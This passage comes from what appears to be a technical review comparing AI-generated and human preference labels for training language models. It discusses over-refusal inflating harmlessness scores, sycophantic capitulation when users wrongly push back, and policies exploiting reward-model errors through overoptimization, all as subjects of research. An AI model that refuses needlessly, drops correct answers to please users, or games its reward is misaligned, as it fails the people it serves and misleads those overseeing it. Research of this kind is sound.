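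Length explains much of the improvement in summaries. Summaries averaged 164 characters from the policy trained on AI labels, 161 from the one trained on human labels and 132 from the SFT policy, and raters often favour longer answers. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. The correction removed more than half of each policy's lead over SFT for summaries, but little of it for helpful dialogue. It also turned the tie between the two trained policies into a 53–47 lead for the one trained on human labels. That shift is surprisingly large for summaries whose average lengths differ by only 2%, and the researchers call the method imperfect. They also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but set it aside because neither set of labels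 meaningfully improved on SFT after the correction.

Two design choices affect how to interpret the ties. The team chose the final version of each policy by shortlisting four checkpoints with high rewards, having a language model compare their answers with the SFT policy's, and inspecting a dozen examples by hand. An AI judge therefore helped select the human-label policy too, which may have narrowed the difference. On the other hand, the team trained both reward models on the same number of labels, so the comparison doesn't reflect the AI judge's main advantage, its lower price. The team estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, so a developer could have bought eleven AI labels for the price of one human label.

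When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they found that the human-label policy sometimes invented details, such as an age the post never gave, while the AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind test on 70 examples, however, raters gave the two policies similar scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence.

For harmless dialogue, raters marked each reply separately as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe. The AI-label reward model was again less accurate than the human-label one, at 69.7% against 72.1%. But 88% of the AI-label policy's replies were harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for SFT. After correcting for length, the figures were 91%, 78% and 64%.

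A policy that declined every request would have a harmless rate of 100%, so some of the AI-label policy's lead could come from excessive caution. The judge's instructions may have encouraged this, since its only task was to choose the more harmful of two responses. In one of the two worked examples in the instructions, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the less harmful reply is a vague request to explain more.

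*Constitutional AI* had already reported that Anthropic's crowdworkers rated models that learned harmlessness from AI labels as less harmful than models trained entirely on human labels. But the constitutional models still learned helpfulness from human labels, and Anthropic had first trained them to criticize and revise their own answers. Lee and colleagues point out that the work did not directly compare human and AI feedback, so other parts of the method may explain some of the advantage.

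### A weaker judge, a better prompt and a direct reward

Lee and colleagues also varied the judge, which makes theirs one of the few studies where agreement rates can be compared with the quality of the resulting policies. All of these policies write summaries, and people rated each one against the same SFT baseline. The policies might have improved less over a baseline trained with a stronger teacher.

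| Source of the reward | Judge's agreement rate | Reward-model accuracy | Win rate against SFT | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |
| Large judge, detailed prompt with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% and 67% | 59% and 63% |
| Large judge, basic prompt | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Small judge, detailed prompt with reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
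| Small judge, rating answers directly | – | – | 74% | 65% |

The large judge with the detailed prompt has two win rates because it appeared in two experiments. The win rates differ by four points even though the labelling recipe was the same, so differences of that size elsewhere in the table may be noise.

Replacing the large judge with the small one lowered agreement with human labels by 15 points, but lowered the win rate against SFT by only three points, from 71% to 68%. The three-point difference has a p-value of 0.07 and disappears after the length correction. The small judge is the same size as the policy, so the policy trained with it wasn't simply learning from a much stronger model.

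How could so poor a judge train so good a policy? One possible explanation is that an agreement rate counts every doubtful verdict in full, while training on soft labels largely ignores them. The small judge chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, and the large judge did so on 18%. Averaging the two orders tends to give such a pair a label near 50–50, which hardly affects the reward model. If each judge was right half the time on these pairs, the small judge was right on about 79% of the rest and the large judge on about 84%:

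$$\frac{0.627 - 0.56\times 0.5}{0.44} \approx 0.79, \qquad \frac{0.780 - 0.18\times 0.5}{0.82} \approx 0.84$$

The judges would then have been five points apart instead of 15 on the labels that contributed most to training. This is a conjecture, because the study does not break agreement down this way.

The reward model results are consistent with many of the small judge's errors being random. The reward model trained on this judge's labels matched people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, while the judge matched them on 62.7% of the pairs used to measure agreement. The comparison is loose because the two sets of pairs are different, but a reward model can agree with people more often than its training labels do if it averages out the errors in those labels.

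By contrast, the experiment with prompts seems to link higher agreement with a better policy. With the basic prompt, the large judge chose the better summary. The detailed prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Agreement rose only from 76.1% to 78.0%, but raters preferred the policy trained with the detailed prompt 59% of the time in a direct comparison, or 55% after the length correction. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that small gains in agreement may noticeably improve the policy, but warned that two policies are too few to generalize from.

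A 1.9-point difference in agreement does not explain so large an effect, since losing 15 points was not ruinous. The prompt probably changed which errors the judge made as well as how many. Writing out its reasoning may also have led the judge to give more extreme labels, which would teach the reward model to leave larger gaps between scores. With the same KL penalty, larger gaps move the policy further. The study does not report the spread of the labels or the rewards, so it can't test either idea.

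The basic prompt's reward model was right on 77.9% of held-out pairs, compared with 74.2% for the detailed prompt's, but people preferred the detailed prompt's policy. The detailed prompt also had higher agreement with human labels, so a developer choosing by agreement rather than reward-model accuracy would have picked the policy people preferred.

In direct-RLAIF, the judge's own ratings serve as the reward. Raters preferred the policy trained on the small judge's ratings to the one trained on its preference labels 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. This counts against another possible explanation for the ties, that such a small policy was already close to the best summaries it could write and had little to gain from better labels. On helpful dialogue, a policy trained with direct ratings beat SFT 66% of the time, even though the judge was the same checkpoint as the starting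 policy. Lee and colleagues suspect that direct ratings did better because they avoid both staleness and the losses of copying the judge into a reward model. The small judge's 62.7% agreement rate did not indicate that it could produce the policy with the highest win rate in the table.

### Consistent and noisy labels in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm*, a 2023 Stanford study by Dubois, Li and colleagues, found a clearer advantage for human labels, although a GPT-4 judge with a single prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%). The team wanted to simulate human labellers so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. They then sampled pairs of the model's answers to another 10,000 instructions and collected labels from 16 crowdworkers and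 several language models.

The team trained reward models on each source of labels and optimized against them with PPO (a common reinforcement learning algorithm), best-of-n, and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on best-of-n answers. Training on human labels led to overoptimization, in which win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rose and then fell. Win rates did not fall this way with GPT-4 labels.

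These results don't show that GPT-4 labels were safe to optimize. People rated the policies trained on human labels, and GPT-4 rated the policies trained on its own labels, so each result measures how well a reward model copied the source of its labels. If GPT-4 favoured something that people dislike, a policy could exploit that preference indefinitely and its measured win rate would keep rising.

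The experiment does show that GPT-4's preferences were easier to copy. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a single label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. The figure was 35% for people and 10% for GPT-4. The agreement rates of 65% and 66% were therefore nearly identical, but the disagreements behind them were of different kinds. When a person disagreed with the majority, the next person often did not share that view, while GPT-4 gave much the same verdict each time. Collecting more labels from GPT-4 would therefore not have corrected its disagreements with people.

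The researchers suspected that the inconsistency of human labels caused the overoptimization. To test this, they made the simulated labels less consistent by using a pool of 13 simulated annotators (GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 with various prompts) and flipping 25% of the labels at random, and overoptimization returned. They then tried each change separately with best-of-n and found that most of the effect came from the random flips. Win rates kept rising with the pool alone, as they did with the single GPT-4 judge, but flipping the single judge's labels appeared to be enough to bring overoptimization back.

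This is consistent with the result that random flips leave the ranking of answers intact, because that result assumes plenty of labels. By the $1/(1-2e)^2$ rule, 10,000 labels with a quarter flipped at random carry about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. When labels are limited, random label errors can therefore cause lasting errors in the reward model's scores, and selecting the best of up to 1,024 answers favors those it scores too high.

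Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%. They chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that caused overoptimization, not because they estimated people to be that noisy.

They also had people rate policies trained on each kind of label, again against text-davinci-003:

| Policy | Win rate with human raters |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
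| PPO on GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| SFT | 44% |
| PPO on noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Training with PPO on GPT-4 labels raised the win rate by six points, about half the eleven-point gain from human labels. Each win rate has a standard error of almost two points, so the five-point gap between the two policies is about two standard errors of the difference.

Human raters thought the best policy trained on the noisy simulated labels was no better than the SFT model, but simulated raters preferred it to text-davinci-003 46.8% of the time, compared with 36.7% for SFT. The noise may not be the only cause, because the pool of judges also included some weaker than GPT-4, and the study has no human ratings for a policy trained on the pool's labels before any were flipped.

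The noisy simulator was still good for comparing training methods, its intended job. When Dubois and colleagues ranked the methods entirely in simulation, the order almost matched the order from human labels and human raters, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Labels can thus be realistic enough for finding the best algorithm and still be poor labels to train on. The researchers describe this as a trade-off and recommend a single consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

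One likely reason human labels won here but only tied in the Google study is that the same small group of crowdworkers labelled the training pairs and rated the finished policies. A policy trained on their labels could learn their particular tastes and then be rated higher for matching them. Lee and colleagues trained on labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected earlier, and presumably had other people rate the results. Neither study tested this explanation, but it also fits the Google result, where the human-label reward model's lead did not carry over to new raters.

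The Stanford policies differed in their training settings as well as their labels. The team tuned the training separately for each label source and settled on a KL coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones.

Some of the improvement from either kind of label may come from a shared preference for longer answers, since Dubois and colleagues did not correct the win rates for length. The crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64% of the time, and both groups liked lists. Best-of-16 increased the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters.

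### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In an April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still cite the Google study for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. Newer work confirms that human labels tend to give better reward models. It offers much less evidence on whether policies trained on the two kinds of feedback still perform equally well, because the closest studies either examine only the reward model or rely mainly on language models to rate the policies.

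In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 votes from Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. They had Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs, and it agreed with the users 68.1% of the time. They then trained small reward models on 45,000 human labels, on 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, and on both sets together. Training on the human labels alone gave the lowest loss on held-out preferences, so adding the AI labels did not help.

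Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from mixing human and AI labels. Their summarization policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Pooling the labels may be the problem. Driss and colleagues also learned a weight for every training example by calculating how a small change in that weight would affect the finished reward model's loss on a small set of trusted preferences. With these weights, the mixture did better than human labels alone, and the Gemini labels alone came much closer to the performance of the human ones. *RLTHF* (2025) had people label only selected pairs, 6% of the data, and raised reward-model accuracy on Anthropic's dialogue data from 74.7% to 89.6%.

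The loss that Driss and colleagues measured may exaggerate the disadvantage of AI labels. Suppose a reward model always ranks answers as Gemini does, and so matches 68% of human votes. If it always gives its preferred answer a probability of 68%, its average loss is 0.63. If training on labels from a very consistent judge has raised that probability to 95%, its loss is 0.99, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer 50%. But both versions would pick the same answer in best-of-n, because they rank the answers identically. The study trained no policies, so its results don't show how much of the gap in loss would have become a gap in quality.

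The closest recent test on finished policies uses simulated AI labels. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) took human preference data, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and then restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs, which left about a third of the labels wrong. They used DPO to train a small Qwen model separately on this mixture and on the original labels, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the resulting models' answers with reference answers from the datasets.

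| Task | SFT | Mixture with flipped labels | Original human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 44.0% | 55.3% | 68.0% |

The mixture gave about half the gain that the original labels did. The paper calls the flipped labels biased, but the errors are random, so this is further evidence that random errors are harmful when data is limited. Xia and colleagues used the true labels to estimate how far the wrong labels had shifted the DPO loss, and subtracted that shift. This raised the win rates to 78.8% and 67.1%, close to the results from the original labels.

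Another version of the experiment used real AI labels, with Qwen3-1.7B as a weak judge and the much larger Qwen3-30B standing in for people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs, almost the same rate as the small judge in the Google study. Training on a mixture of their labels gave about two-thirds of the gain from training on the larger model's labels alone, compared with half in the experiment with random flips. A real judge's errors may therefore do less harm than the same number of random flips, perhaps because they fall mostly on pairs where the two answers are about equally good. But Qwen3-30B also rated the finished policies, while GPT-4o-mini rated those in the random-flip experiment, so the two fractions are only roughly comparable.

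The training algorithm may also matter. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compares policies trained on 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's data with policies trained on labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people who compared the answers preferred the probe-label policy when training used IPO, a relative of DPO, but the original-label policy when it used DPO. They judged only 250 pairs across six comparisons, about 40 per comparison, which is too few to tell a modest difference from chance.

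*PrivacyAlign* suggests that a judge's value depends heavily on what it is shown. In this study, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write messages on a user's behalf without leaking private details or omitting what the recipient needs. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on pairs of such messages and used them to build two kinds of reward. The first came from a judge trained to predict people's preferences and whether people would say that a message leaked. The second came from a judge without this training, which was shown the human annotations of two example answers whenever it scored new answers to the same prompt. For both rewards, the policy and the judge started from the same checkpoint, so neither reward relied on a stronger model.

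The outcome was the share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything important:

| Starting model | Before training | Trained judge | Trained judge's accuracy | Untrained judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 77.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 77.0% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 83.0% | 32.6% |

Judges that were not trained on the annotations were right on only 43% to 52% of test pairs (with ties as a third possible answer), and using one of them as the reward made the policy worse than before. The trained judges had high accuracy, but their policies still showed a systematic error. These judges had learned about leaks but had no labels for omissions, so their policies avoided leaks partly by leaving out useful information. With the most accurate of these judges, leaks fell from 56% to 28% of messages, while omissions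 rose from 53% to 62%.

Human judgment therefore helped more when the judge could read it, including the explanations, than when training reduced it to preferences and leak labels. The size of that advantage is less certain. Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the trained policies with the help of human annotations of example answers to each test prompt. The better-performing reward had also used such annotations, so the test may have favoured it.

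## How much of the gain comes from the strength of the teacher model

Many of the win rates so far compare a trained policy with its SFT starting point, so they depend on how good that starting point was. In many open recipes, one model (the teacher) wrote the example answers for SFT and a stronger model (the judge) supplied the preference labels. If the policy then improves, it may be because the judge was stronger than the teacher. The developer might have got the same improvement by having the judge write the examples.

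### Imitating the judge

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested the effect of teacher strength with about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. GPT-3.5 had written the original answers, and the researchers had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same prompts, which gave them three possible teachers. GPT-4 and Claude also served as judges.

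In the runs with AI feedback, a pretrained model first imitated the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, a small share because Llama 7B had gained little from imitating more. For each remaining prompt, the researchers paired the teacher's answer with one from the newly tuned policy, and the judge chose between them. DPO then trained the policy on these labels. Including the teacher's answer worked better than pairing two of the policy's own, so the design favoured AI feedback. The competing policies imitated a teacher's answers to all the prompts and had no preference training.

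The test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares a policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The evaluator was always the model that had judged the training pairs, and it used the same instructions for both tasks.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback raised win rates substantially, often by more than 10 points, except that Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's labels. But for every base model, policies that only imitated GPT-4's answers matched or beat those trained on GPT-4's feedback, and the same was true of Claude's answers and feedback. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, feedback added little or nothing to imitation. With Claude in both roles, Llama 7B ended up worse after imitation followed by feedback than after imitating Claude on all the prompts.

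Sharma and colleagues then looked into why Llama 7B had gained so little. Its answers might have made uninformative pairs, or the model itself might have been poor at learning from preferences. They swapped the preference data between Llama 7B and Mistral 7B to find out:

| Policy being trained | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
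| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the model being trained moved the win rate by 23.5 points, while changing the source of the answers moved it by only 2.6, about one standard error of the difference. The choice of pretrained model therefore mattered far more than the source of the answers the judge compared. However, the two datasets may have been more similar than they look, because half of the answers in each came from GPT-3.5 if the researchers built the pairs in the usual way.

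Pairing the teacher's answers with the policy's own also makes DPO resemble imitation. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that if chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. Suppose that the judge always prefers the teacher's answer to the policy's. Then $\pi_w$ is the teacher and $\pi_l$ is the SFT policy, which is also $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. At $\beta = 1$ the SFT policy cancels out, and the optimum is an exact copy of the teacher. The labels would add nothing to knowing who wrote each answer. Sharma and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, which raises the ratio to the 20th power, so their training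 aimed beyond imitation but in the same direction.

### Perfect labels on poor answers

A toy problem illustrates another reason imitation can do better. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, each with its own reward. Sharma and colleagues used 100 actions, ranked by true reward. The teacher mostly chose actions around the 80th percentile, and the student around the 40th.

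The student imitates the teacher by learning from 500,000 of the teacher's actions, and so also ends up choosing actions near the 80th percentile. For AI feedback, the student samples 500,000 pairs of its own actions, and the true reward determines the label on each pair. A reward model $\hat r$ learns from these labels, and the final policy is the exact optimum for it, $\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp(\hat r(a)/0.1)$, where $\pi_s$ is the original student. This policy is better than the original student but clearly worse than the student that imitated the teacher.

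No judge could have given better labels, but the student hardly ever tries the best actions. If its choices were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 places (an assumed figure), the 80th place would be five standard deviations above its average, and a million samples would probably not include any action that good. The reward model would then have no data on the best actions, and the small value of $\pi_s(a)$ would keep their probability low. Reducing the KL penalty would move the policy further, but also let it exploit errors in $\hat r$.

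An agreement rate would greatly overstate the value of this judge's feedback because of the answers it was given to compare. A better student could reverse the result, since imitation copies the teacher's bad choices along with its good ones, while preference training concentrates on the best actions in the data. If the student sometimes sampled actions above the 80th percentile, feedback could produce a better policy than imitation.

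The main result comes from training with DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and the bandit example suggests that it may not fully extend to reinforcement learning, which keeps sampling new answers. There, a student that moved from the 40th percentile to the 50th would begin to find actions at the 60th. In Lee and colleagues' Google study, reinforcement learning improved a policy even though the judge was the policy's own starting checkpoint, so a gain does not require a stronger judge.

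Sharma and colleagues do not extend their claim to human feedback, where the gains over SFT are well documented. A language model does not find it hard to write good answers the way people do, and comparing two answers may even take it more compute than writing one, because it has to read both.

### Imitation can harm a model that is already well trained

These experiments started from pretrained models, which had a lot to learn from a teacher's answers. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) instead started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the teacher in one run and the judge in others. As a judge, it scored each answer either as a whole or against a checklist of requirements written for that prompt, with small programs checking items such as required keywords.

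| Further training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 36.2 | 78.1 |
| Imitating the 72B model | 32.6 | 33.3 | 73.5 |
| 72B model as judge, overall score | 51.0 | 33.4 | 76.1 |
| 72B model as judge, checklists | 54.6 | 37.1 | 84.1 |

Imitating the stronger model made the policy worse on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which report win rates on general requests, and on InFoBench, which measures how many detailed requirements an answer meets. Using the stronger model as an ordinary judge did not help either, but the checklists did.

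The two judging methods were compared using equally strong judges, so the improvement must come from better labels. Part of it comes from the checking programs rather than the judge's own opinion. The advantage of feedback over imitation was less clear when training began with the pretrained version of the 7B model. In that case, the model trained to imitate ordinary chat answers satisfied all the constraints on 55.8% of prompts in the FollowBench benchmark, compared with 51.7% for the model trained on checklist feedback, but it did much worse on Arena-Hard.

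### Learning from two weak models

Preference training can improve a model even when the answers it trains on are no better than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between the two answers in a pair is enough to learn from, even if both are poor.

Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The model had learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, and it went far beyond the numbers in either answer.

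They then applied the idea to *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe. Its developers had sampled answers from a pool of models, many of them much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter policy, and had GPT-4o rate them. Geng and colleagues replaced these pairs with answers from two small models and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. No judge read the answers. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, mainly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding:

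| Preference data for the 8B policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model scored 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the policy before training, so after training the policy surpassed both models it learned from. DPO with the 3B model's answers also did better than SFT on answers from a 72B model. The starting policy had already been trained to imitate answers written by people and by GPT-4o, which left less for another strong teacher to add, so this does not necessarily contradict the ShareGPT result.

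A mathematical model shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Represent each model as a linear classifier, and let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the correct ones. On normally distributed inputs its accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. The student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, with cosine $\alpha_c$, to those of a worse one, with cosine $\alpha_r$. On average, each update moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ improves at first if

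$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors.

If a student is right 80% of the time and its teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. The left-hand side is then 0.096, and the student improves unless $s$ exceeds about 0.12. With many parameters, unrelated errors hardly overlap and $s$ is close to zero. The proof covers a simplified loss, and language models trained on similar text may well share more errors than this analysis assumes. Still, the proof shows that the student may not improve when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the worse teacher does.

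Studies disagree on how much the quality of the chosen answer matters. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that scores rose with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Once the chosen answers were as good as the policy's own, better ones added little. Training the policy to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently helped, even when the gap stayed the same, and that the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. The studies agree that making a bad rejected answer worse helps little. Pan and colleagues also think it unreasonable to expect a policy to become much better than the chosen answers, but the results with small Qwen models are at least a partial counterexample.

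### Changing only the labels

GPT-4o agreed with the rule of always preferring the larger model on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. Replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's therefore changed about one label in five, but the average score differed by only half a point. The agreement rate is high for a rule that ignores both answers, since GPT-4 agreed with people on 65% of pairs in AlpacaFarm. Agreement rates depend heavily on how different the two answers are, and pairs from models of unequal strength inflate them.

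Relabelling affected benchmarks differently, which the average does not show. GPT-4o's labels raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4, but lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues suspect that a preference for length caused the drop, since the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

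The Tülu 3 developers compared judges more directly. Five models labelled the same answers to 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and the team trained a policy on each set of labels. Average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Training settings mattered much more than the choice among these judges. In separate runs on UltraFeedback, changing the learning rate, KL coefficient and number of epochs moved the average between 46.8 and 57.3.

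This does not mean that any judge is good enough. All five were capable models, and *Tulu 3* does not report how often their labels matched human labels or one another's. Most of the benchmarks also test knowledge and reasoning, where preference labels have limited influence. On AlpacaEval, which depends more on the judge's preferences, scores ranged from 18.6 to 21.5.

### Correct labels that teach the wrong thing

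*Olmo 3* (2025), a later open recipe, uses the delta learning principle to build half of the preference data for its 7B chat model. In these 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model's answer is usually better, so human raters would probably agree with most of these labels. But training on these pairs taught the policy to give in when users wrongly contradicted it.

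*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up correct answers when challenged. It used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and followed each answer with an objection such as "Are you sure?" The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%. Training only on the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 35%, and reversing their labels lowered it to 0.6%.

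The data contained no examples of a model giving in to a mistaken user, and when exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, the label favoured that answer only 10.6% of the time. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the policy apparently learned this tendency from subtle differences spread across many pairs. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not help. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. This fits the formula for the DPO optimum, which rewards whatever the chosen model does more often than the rejected one.

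The other large part of the data came from GPT-4.1, which chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on that part alone produced less than half the full increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that using many models reduces the chance that one highly sycophantic model writes all the preferred answers. A judge can therefore be useful even if a simple rule would produce much the same labels and the same benchmark average.

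### Preference leakage

The evaluator can also distort the comparison between imitation and feedback. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) studied what happens when the model that rates a policy is related to the model that produced the policy's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the three teachers as evaluators.

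Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that evaluator $j$ gives to the student of model $i$. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right], \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

The score is zero if two evaluators agree about the students, and 20% if each gives its own student a 60% win rate over the other's.

| Evaluators and their students | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
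|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score of 23.6% corresponds to each evaluator giving its own student a win rate of about 62%. The effect is absent between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because they have similar preferences. The score measures only how far two evaluators disagree in favour of their own students, so it cannot show which is closer to human opinion.

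Li and colleagues examined the pair with GPT-4o and Gemini more closely, using Mistral-7B students. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models from the same series replaced the original evaluators, and to 2.8% with older models from the same companies. The evaluators could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which student had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so each teacher had left recognizable traces. In a later test with a newer Gemini model, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting had nearly the same effect.

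Leakage was much weaker when the related model supplied only preference labels. Students trained by DPO on labels from GPT-4o or Gemini had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the two models' answers. The DPO students had first imitated answers from human-written datasets, so the two groups differed in more than the training method. Even so, the result suggests that training on a model's text transfers its preferences more strongly than training on its labels.

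This weakens the case that imitation is as good as AI feedback. In the ShareGPT experiments, GPT-4 rated the policies trained to imitate GPT-4, and Claude rated those trained to imitate Claude. If leakage was similar there, it raised the ratings for imitation more than those for feedback. Having Claude rate the policies trained to imitate GPT-4, or having people rate all the policies, would have shown how much of the advantage came from style.

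### Isolating the effect of the labels

A policy can also get worse for reasons unrelated to its labels. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that preference training on pairs of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B answers initially made the model less accurate than its SFT version. Instella-MoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and a mechanism spreads the tokens evenly among them. During DPO, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens with this mechanism on and 5% with it off. With the mechanism off, DPO on the same preference data improved the quality of the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

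To find out what a judge's labels contribute, a developer can train one policy on them and another on labels from a rule that ignores what the answers say, such as always preferring the larger model's answer. Both runs should start from the same policy, use the same answer pairs, and be tuned equally well. A third policy, trained to imitate the judge's answers, would show whether labeling was the best use of the judge. People, or at least a model unrelated to the judge, should then rate the three policies' answers.

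The Google study's comparison of human and AI labels meets most of these conditions, so its near-ties are evidence about the labels. Its win rates over SFT are weaker evidence of how useful either set of labels was, because both sets might have added less if the teacher had been better.

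## Whether reward-model accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

A comparison of two or three policies can show what one judge's labels contributed. Testing whether accuracy predicts policy quality in general requires many reward models of varying accuracy, a policy optimized against each, and a measure of each policy's true quality. People can't supply that measure at scale, because estimating even one preference probability takes many labels and the differences between policies are often small. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model as the gold standard, since it can score any number of answers.

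As with the GPT-4 ratings in AlpacaFarm, the design measures only how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels. It does not measure how well that source reflects what people want.

### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues used a gold standard with 6 billion parameters and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. They then tracked the gold reward as a policy moved away from its starting point. With distance defined as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and the starting policy's reward set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

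$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

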